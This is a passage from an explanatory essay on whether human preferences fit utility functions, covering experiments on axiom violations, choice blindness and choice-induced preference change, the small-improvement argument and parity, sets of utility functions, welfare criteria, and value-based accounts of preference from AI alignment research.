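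People might also change their choices just because an experimenter has pointed out that they broke a rule. The opposite rules help us check this. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one axiom at a time and found that people corrected their choices significantly more often for the real axiom than for its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second axiom says that if you choose something from three options, you should still choose it when one of the others is removed. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, with a smaller effect. For the separate independence axiom, Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study had found that people brought their choices into line with the axiom and with its opposite equally often, in 31% of cases.

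Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design to give people a fairer chance to reject the axioms. They left out the silly opposite rules, let people revise all their choices, and picked lotteries that someone might have a reason to choose "wrongly". In one pair, the prizes depended on a random number:

| Chance | First lottery | Second lottery |
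|---|---|---|
| 18% | €0 | €9 |
| 20% | €30 | €9 |
| 42% | €9 | €0 |
| 20% | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of €30. The first has a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the first is better if we consider only the chances of each prize. But someone who takes it has a 20% chance of getting nothing and learning that the other lottery would have paid €30. A person who hates regret might sensibly choose the second.

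Among the 237 participants, about a quarter of the cases were clear violations that the researchers could classify. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and obeying it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting it and still breaking it. About 70% of these violations were intentional.

Much of the apparent reversal of the earlier result comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had initially accepted the axiom. When Herweg and colleagues did the same, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom, including from 73% to 43% for transitivity. But someone who had rejected an axiom at the start and was too bored to revise anything would count as breaking it intentionally.

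People sometimes become more coherent when they see a conflict, most reliably when they have contradicted themselves in a simple way. They are much less willing to give up choices that violate independence, an axiom that a cardinal utility function requires. Even when someone wants to obey an axiom, it doesn't determine which choice they should change. In Allais's draw, a person can satisfy independence by taking the safer option both times or the riskier option both times.

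### Reading a purpose into the past

People correcting a violation need some idea of what they want. Benson-Tilsen, in *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?*, suggests that they often get it by interpreting their own past behaviour. On this hypothesis, a person in effect asks what a coherent agent would have been trying to do by acting as they did, then adopts the answer as a goal. Although no such agent existed, the person now has the goal and pursues it more deliberately than before.

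After months of reading the news when she meant to run, Ruth might conclude that she cares a lot about world affairs. She might then subscribe to a newspaper and join a campaign. Carruthers thinks people often misread their habits in this way. Benson-Tilsen adds that such a mistaken belief can become true.

He offers many possible examples. Infants pay special attention to snakes without clearly fearing them. Perhaps a child later takes this interest as a sign that snakes matter, guesses that they matter because they are dangerous, and comes to fear them. Someone who puts a small sign for a cause in their window is more likely to agree to a large, ugly one in the garden, perhaps because they learned from putting up the first that they care about the cause. People who help someone may come to care about that person, and people who pursue money for what it buys may come to want it for its own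 sake. People can also interpret others this way, as when a child sees adults reading the Torah in public and concludes that study is valuable.

Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that almost any behaviour has several interpretations, but he gives no criterion for choosing between them. He asks why the child doesn't conclude that snakes are good to eat, and notes that infants are fascinated by faces too, yet few people grow up to fear faces. He also asks what the hypothesis would not "explain". The window sign has a similar problem, because a good deed sometimes makes people feel entitled to do less afterwards.

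Predictions unique to this hypothesis are also hard to find. People who adopt a cause merely to impress others should lose interest when nobody is watching, whereas someone who has really taken on the goal should carry on. This test is useful but doesn't distinguish a new value from an old one that the person has finally noticed. Ruth, for example, may have been reading the news because she had cared about world affairs all along.

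We could tell these apart if we could give people a past that didn't come from their values and see whether they adopted values to match. Several well-known experiments come close to this.

### Learning what you like from what you did

The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory in the late 1960s. He argued that when people's feelings are weak or unclear, they work out their attitudes much as an observer would, from what they did and the circumstances. Benson-Tilsen mentions the theory as similar to his own, though Bem was mostly explaining what people say about their attitudes, not how they acquire goals.

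Bem used the theory to reinterpret a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith. Students did a very dull task and then told the next participant that it was enjoyable. Those who received $1 for saying so later rated the task more highly than those who received $20. Festinger thought that the $1 group felt uncomfortable about lying for so little and changed their opinion to relieve the discomfort. Bem thought that the $1 group concluded they must have liked the task, since $1, unlike $20, was too little to explain why they had praised it.

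Later evidence gave some support to Festinger. In 1974 Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave people a pill before they wrote an essay against their own views. Those who believed the pill would make them tense didn't change their views to match the essay, presumably because they blamed their discomfort on the pill. But a 2024 study across 39 laboratories found that people who felt free to refuse to write such an essay changed their attitudes no more than people who had to write it. This is a problem for both theories, since writing the essay by choice should cause more discomfort and be better evidence of what a person believes.

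Experiments on choice blindness are more directly relevant. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and others showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed the switch at the time in only about one case in eight. In the other cases they gave reasons, some of which could only have come from the wrong photograph. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

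In a 2014 study, Johansson and his colleagues showed people the same pairs of faces twice and asked them to choose each time. People were more likely to pick a face they had originally rejected if they had been led to believe they chose it. In 2018 Thomas Strandberg and others secretly altered people's answers to a political survey, and people who accepted the altered answers as their own shifted their opinions in that direction. The shift was still there a week later, and it was larger when people had explained the altered answer.

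These people adopted preferences to fit choices they hadn't made, so the new preferences can't have produced those choices. But most people have no strong preference between two strangers' faces, and many have only vague views on the details of tax policy. The experiments don't show that false feedback could give someone a new career or make them stop loving their children.

Ordinary choices may have the same effect. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let them choose between two, and then asked them to rate the appliances again. They usually rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. For decades, psychologists took this as proof that choosing something makes people like it more.

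In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the same pattern can appear when nobody's preferences change. Suppose Ruth likes one print slightly more than another, and her ratings would average 5.5 and 4.5 if she rated them many times. Today she happens to give both a 5. If we ask her to choose, she will probably take the one she likes more. When she rates them again, we should expect 5.5 and 4.5, so it will look as if choosing widened the gap by a point. But her choice only revealed a preference that her first ratings had missed. To confirm this, Chen and Risen had people rate the items twice before choosing. The gap between the items they went on to choose and the ones they rejected still grew from the first rating to the second.

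Researchers have since tried to remove this artefact. In 2010 Tali Sharot and others told people they were choosing between two holiday destinations that would flash up too briefly to see. The screen actually showed nonsense, so the choices couldn't reveal what people liked. People still raised their ratings of the destinations they thought they had chosen, but not of those a computer chose for them. A 2021 meta-analysis by Maya Enisman and others of 43 studies designed to avoid the artefact found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

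Chen and Risen were therefore right about the older experiments, but choosing does seem to change preferences somewhat. This happens mostly when people already liked the options about equally, where we would expect their existing values to influence the choice least.

### More than one way to become coherent

Suppose Ruth notices that her preferences between running, staying at home and a party go in a circle, and wants to fix this by changing as little as possible. She can reverse any one of the three:

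- If she gives up preferring a party to running, she ranks running first, then home, then the party.
- If she gives up preferring running to staying at home, she ranks home first, then the party, then running.
- If she gives up preferring staying at home to a party, she ranks the party first, then running, then home.

Each ranking keeps two of her three original preferences and puts a different option first. The rankings are equally coherent, so avoiding the money pump gives her no reason to pick one over another. Grace gives a milder example, in which a creature will trade a red ball for anything from ten to fifteen blue ones. She expects it to settle on something like twelve, rather than adopt an unrelated goal such as riding dolphins. That seems right, but it could just as well settle on eleven or fourteen.

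Ruth could also interpret her past in several ways. She could conclude from her evenings with the news that she cares about world affairs, or that she needs more rest than she had admitted. Whichever conclusion she adopts will affect what she does next, so next year she will have more evidence for it. A friend's remark at the right moment might be enough to determine which one she adopts.

In some conflicts, careful reflection may reveal that only one of these endpoints is really hers. If Ruth's preference for a party over running is a passing whim, she will probably drop it however we present the problem. We could test this by pointing out the cycle in a different order on different occasions, or by asking her to defend different choices first. If she always arrived at the same ranking, that would be good evidence that something in her had favoured it from the start. If the ranking depended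 on which choice she defended first, we would have to conclude that her earlier values did not settle it.

The experiments suggest that both things happen. People don't seem to adopt every preference an experimenter suggests, but when they have only a slight preference, making a choice or falsely remembering one can change it. So if Ruth ends up with a consistent ranking, it doesn't follow that she had it before, though it may still be her own ranking now. If she joins the campaign, gives up her weekends for it and finds other ways to help when it closes down, she cares about world affairs by any reasonable test. But she would be wrong to say that this was why she was on the sofa in the first place.

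## What can be said about the values of a person who has no utility function?

A person can have definite values without ranking everything. A woman who can't decide whether to be a vet or a violinist may still be sure that she would rather do either than sell insurance, and that she would like either career more if it paid better.

Suppose the vet's job now comes with an extra £1,000 a year. She would be glad of the money if she became a vet, but it probably wouldn't make up her mind. Raz gave a similar example about a lawyer and a clarinettist. Philosophers call the reasoning behind it the small-improvement argument:

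1. She doesn't prefer either career to the other.
2. She prefers being a vet with the raise to being a vet without it.
3. She doesn't prefer being a vet with the raise to being a violinist.
4. So she isn't indifferent between the two careers.

The sunny run showed in the same way that Ruth wasn't indifferent between running and staying at home. If the argument describes the woman correctly, no utility function fits her preferences. If the two careers had equal utility, the raise would make her prefer the vet's job, and if they had unequal utility, she would already prefer one of them. *Why Not Subagents?* calls preferences like hers "strongly incomplete". The idea is older than Raz's example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces a version about preferences to the 1950s, when Savage hinted at it and Duncan Luce credited it to Howard Raiffa.

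Raz thinks cases like this are normal, because people usually face several options that their reasons support, none more strongly than the rest. An opponent might object that if the woman sees no stronger reason to be a vet, she can't explain, even to herself, why she became one. Raz answers that her reasons explain why the career was worth choosing, and that something else, such as a want that reason allows but doesn't require, explains why she chose it over the violin.

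In *Beyond ‘Rationalism’*, Bridges (2023) agrees with Raz about the reasons but doubts that the second question always has an answer. If someone drives downtown to get a haircut, "to get a haircut" can be all the explanation we want, even if it leaves open why she didn't take the train. On either view, we can't infer a ranking from the fact that someone chose for a good reason. If the woman becomes a vet because she loves animals, she may never have ranked that career above music.

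### Ignorance, vagueness or parity

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, responds to the suggestion that the woman prefers one career and just hasn't found out which. In Chang's example, you taste a sharp, full-bodied coffee and a soothing, fragrant tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. There seems to be nothing left to find out, because you have both drinks in front of you and you are the authority on how they taste to you.

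This is convincing about drinks, but the woman has never lived as a vet or a violinist, so some of her hesitation probably comes from ignorance. Chang's other example is closer to her case. A committee has read everything two philosophers have written, argued about it at length, and concluded that neither has shown more talent. Chang thinks the members have positive evidence for this conclusion and don't merely lack evidence for a different one. We could look for similar evidence by letting the woman spend six months in each job. If the £1,000 still made no difference, it would be harder to believe that she only lacked information.

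Another possibility is that "better" is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't help. In the same way, it might be neither true nor false that being a vet is better for her. Broome argues that vagueness explains all the apparent gaps between values, though his argument uses a principle that many philosophers reject. *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues more modestly that small improvement arguments can't by themselves show whether a comparison is vague or missing.

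Chang thinks the two careers are "on a par", which she proposes as a fourth way for things to compare, besides better, worse and equally good. To show that such options are comparable, she considers Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. We can imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone obviously less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and Chang thinks one small step along the series can't turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones. So Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

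But similar reasoning seems to prove that nobody is bald, since losing one hair never makes a man bald. Chang expects this objection and argues that her cases aren't borderline, but other philosophers still dispute the step. We don't need to settle it here. If the woman is only ignorant, she may have a utility function she hasn't discovered yet. If her preference is vague, several functions describe her equally well. If the careers are on a par or can't be compared at all, any single function would misdescribe her.

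### A set of utility functions

We can describe the woman more accurately with several utility functions at once. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok worked out what remains of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem without completeness. If someone's preferences between lotteries over a finite list of outcomes satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, there is a set of utility functions, U, such that

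p is at least as good as q for her if and only if p's expected utility is at least as high as q's for every function in U.

If p does better on one function and q on another, she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, describe such a person as reserving judgement. The rule resembles giving each of Ruth's drives a veto, but the functions needn't correspond to separate parts of anyone's mind. When the set contains only one function, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility.

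Here are two functions with made-up numbers for the woman's options. The first gives more weight to working with animals, and the second to music.

| Career | Function A | Function B |
|---|---|---|
| Vet | 80 | 60 |
| Vet with £1,000 more | 81 | 61 |
| Violinist | 60 | 80 |
| Teacher | 65 | 65 |
| Insurance seller | 20 | 20 |

Both functions rank the better-paid vet above the ordinary one, and every other job above selling insurance, so she has all of these preferences. The functions rank the vet and the violinist differently, even after the raise. If every extra £1,000 adds one point, she needs a raise of at least £20,000 as a vet before she prefers that job to being a violinist.

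Averaging the two columns into a single number would misrepresent the person's values. The vet and the violinist would both score 70 and the better-paid vet 71, so the extra £1,000 would decide the choice, even though it does not decide it for this person. The average also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling all of A's numbers leaves A's ranking of every lottery unchanged, but it would raise the vet's average to 110 and the violinist's to only 100.

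Oddly, the model implies that the woman would rather toss a coin between her two favourite careers, vet and violinist, than teach, even though she has no preference between teaching and either career. Each career beats teaching on one function and loses on the other, but the toss has an expected utility of 70 on both, which is higher than teaching's. Someone might reasonably refuse the toss because it is sure to leave them with a career they don't prefer to teaching, but they would then violate one of the remaining axioms.

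The set leaves the two careers unranked, but Chang would also object that it doesn't distinguish options that are on a par from options that have nothing to do with each other.

### Experiments on incomplete preferences

Missing preferences are hard to detect because most experiments make people choose. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) let people decline without penalty. More than 1,300 people took part in the online experiments. In the main version, participants compared bets on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One bet, for example, paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. Participants could say that they preferred one bet, that they were indifferent, or that they didn't know. The researchers used the answers to estimate each person's preferences. They then paid each person according to what the estimate implied that person would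 choose in a question they never saw, so guessing would only have made the estimate worse.

In the main sample, 39% of people said at least once that they didn't know, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. Uncertainty about the word of the day doesn't seem to have been the main reason. Among people who were sure how likely a verb was, 36% said at least once that they didn't know, compared with 43% of those who were unsure. When the researchers told people the odds, about as many gave that answer at least once. When the options were more complicated and ambiguous, 76% did.

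Nielsen and Rigotti also made the same people choose between the same bets without the option of saying they didn't know. Of these people, 95% chose at least once against a preference they had stated when they were free not to answer. Some of these reversals must be slips, so we shouldn't conclude that 95% have incomplete preferences. But people reversed themselves most often on the questions where others had said they didn't know, which we wouldn't expect from random slips. Forcing people to choose also produced many more violations of transitivity, and gaps and ties in their preferences could explain about a third of those violations.

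A second experiment, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), found that about half of its participants behaved as a theory of incomplete preferences predicts, and that mistakes didn't explain the pattern. In that theory, however, a person has one utility function and several estimates of the odds. The gaps in their preferences come from their beliefs, so the result is weaker evidence that their values are incomplete.

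These experiments all used small sums of money, which people should find easy to compare. *Hard Cases of Comparison* (Messerli and Reuter, 2017) asked about careers instead. In one example, a person is choosing between life as a lawyer and life as an artist, and then the lawyer's job gains two extra days of holiday. In such hard cases, a significant majority gave the combination of answers in the small-improvement argument. Messerli and Reuter call this a failure of transitivity, but these answers needn't involve a cycle. A person with a set of utility functions would give the same answers while having transitive preferences.

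They also tried to find out whether people regard such options as incomparable. They reasoned that if two careers can't be compared, anyone who accepts the law job for enough extra holiday must be choosing it for the holiday, so people who care more about holidays should need fewer extra days. They concluded from their results that people regard some hard cases as roughly comparable. But people who value holidays highly should need fewer days on almost any theory, including the two-function theory above, so the test doesn't separate the theories very well.

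### Judging what is good for such a person

Economists often assume that people are better off when they get what they prefer. In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a version of this assumption for people whose choices depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as which option is the default. Bernheim and Rangel rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the conditions.

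This removes the circle in Ruth's evenings. Suppose she picks the party when all three options are available. Running still ranks above staying in, because she never stays in when she could run, and the party still ranks above running, because she never runs when she could go to the party. But staying in and the party are unranked, because she stays in when the party is the only alternative and goes to the party when she could also run. Bernheim and Rangel proved that their relation never contains a cycle, as long as the person would choose something from every set of options.

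It also gives sensible results when a person's valuations vary within a range. Suppose one student would pay up to $56 for Ariely's keyboard after writing down a high number, but only up to $16 after writing down a low one. The keyboard is then better for that student than any sum below $16, worse than any sum above $56, and unranked against the sums in between.

Because the relation is so cautious, it often leaves out the comparison we care about. At eight in the morning Ruth plans to run, but at six she sits down with her phone, so if we count both choices, we can't conclude that running is better for her. A single slip is enough to remove a ranking, and nearly everyone in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment reversed themselves at least once. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow economists to discard a choice if there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the options, as when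 an American in London looks the wrong way and steps into the road. That doesn't help with Ruth, who knows what she is doing when she picks up her phone.

Consistent choices also pose a problem. If Sam buys cigarettes in every condition we observe, the relation ranks smoking above not smoking, even if he has been trying to quit for years.

Many behavioural economists would instead ask what Ruth or Sam would choose with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected that this treats a human being as an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a psychological shell. The economists expect to find consistent preferences once they have corrected the errors the shell causes. Infante and his colleagues saw no psychological evidence for such an agent.

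We can see their point with a cafeteria customer who takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Seeing the cake first may make the customer want it more, even if they are well informed and reason well. Someone with unlimited intelligence could feel the same. If we say that the display caused an error, we have to say which of the two choices was the mistake, and we couldn't work that out by reasoning better.

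Hausman replied that economists can correct a particular mistake without assuming that the person has a complete set of underlying preferences. This is right about someone who misreads a price, but it helps less with the cake, where the only sign of an error is that the customer chose differently on another day.

Sugden considers what opportunities a person has instead of asking which option is best for them. In work published from 2004 onwards, he argues that people have an interest in being able to get whatever they turn out to want, even if their wants are inconsistent. On this view, someone advising the woman with two possible careers could help her keep up her music while she applies to veterinary school, without needing to know what she will finally prefer.

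But Sam may want cigarettes to be harder to buy, and Ruth might be grateful if someone locked her phone away at six. Sugden thinks that people want such restrictions less often than economists suppose, and that a responsible person can treat even impulsive choices as their own. Sam might not see his evenings that way. Opportunities can also conflict. If veterinary school leaves the woman no time to practise, her adviser has to compare one set of opportunities with another, and so faces the same gap between the careers as before.

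### Values behind the preferences

So far we have taken preferences as given and asked how to represent them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is the wrong place to start. The paper discusses AI systems that try to learn what people want, but its argument is about people. It points out that a preference shows only that someone puts one thing ahead of another. People form preferences from reasons and from values such as health, beauty and honesty, and a utility function leaves these out.

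Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people often decide in three steps. A woman choosing between careers, for example, first judges them by each of her values separately, such as how useful the work is and how much beauty it involves. She then tries to trade these judgements off against each other, which may give her only a partial ranking. Finally, she picks a career that fits whatever ranking she has. The researchers don't claim that people always follow these steps, since habit can replace them.

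Their own example of a trade-off that may be impossible is a person who must either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. If the person has a utility function, there is always some rate at which the person would exchange political freedom for material security. They conclude that utility functions are "at best" approximations, partly because of experiments like Nielsen and Rigotti's.

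Knowing the values behind a preference can help us predict choices that the person hasn't yet faced. If the woman wants to be a vet because she likes caring for animals, she may be interested in running a wildlife sanctuary, but if she wants a respected profession, she may not be. We can't work out her reason from the number 80. But this account depends mostly on its second step, and we would need to know much more about how people carry out that step before we could predict which trade-offs they will make. When a person has made several judgements, it also isn't always clear which should have authority. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes this point about preferences, which people have at different levels and over different lengths of time.

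A defender of utility functions can accept much of this and reply that an approximation is enough. Nielsen and Rigotti are fairly sympathetic to that reply. They think people have real gaps in their preferences, but so few in simple choices between bets that forced-choice experiments still measure tastes reasonably well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also grant that utility functions are useful because they are compact. Nobody could write down a separate comparison for every pair of possible lives.

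*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) considers a similar defence, that a person has complete preferences but occasionally departs from them at random. It replies that some of the departures aren't random, because people's preferences shift systematically with how the options are presented. The defence therefore works better for some choices than for others.

We can judge how good the approximation is by measuring how large an improvement it takes to settle a choice. If an extra £10 a year were enough to decide between the two careers, a single utility function would describe the woman with little error. In the table, it takes £20,000. Any single function that fits her other preferences would therefore imply that a much smaller raise, or none at all, is enough to settle her choice of career.
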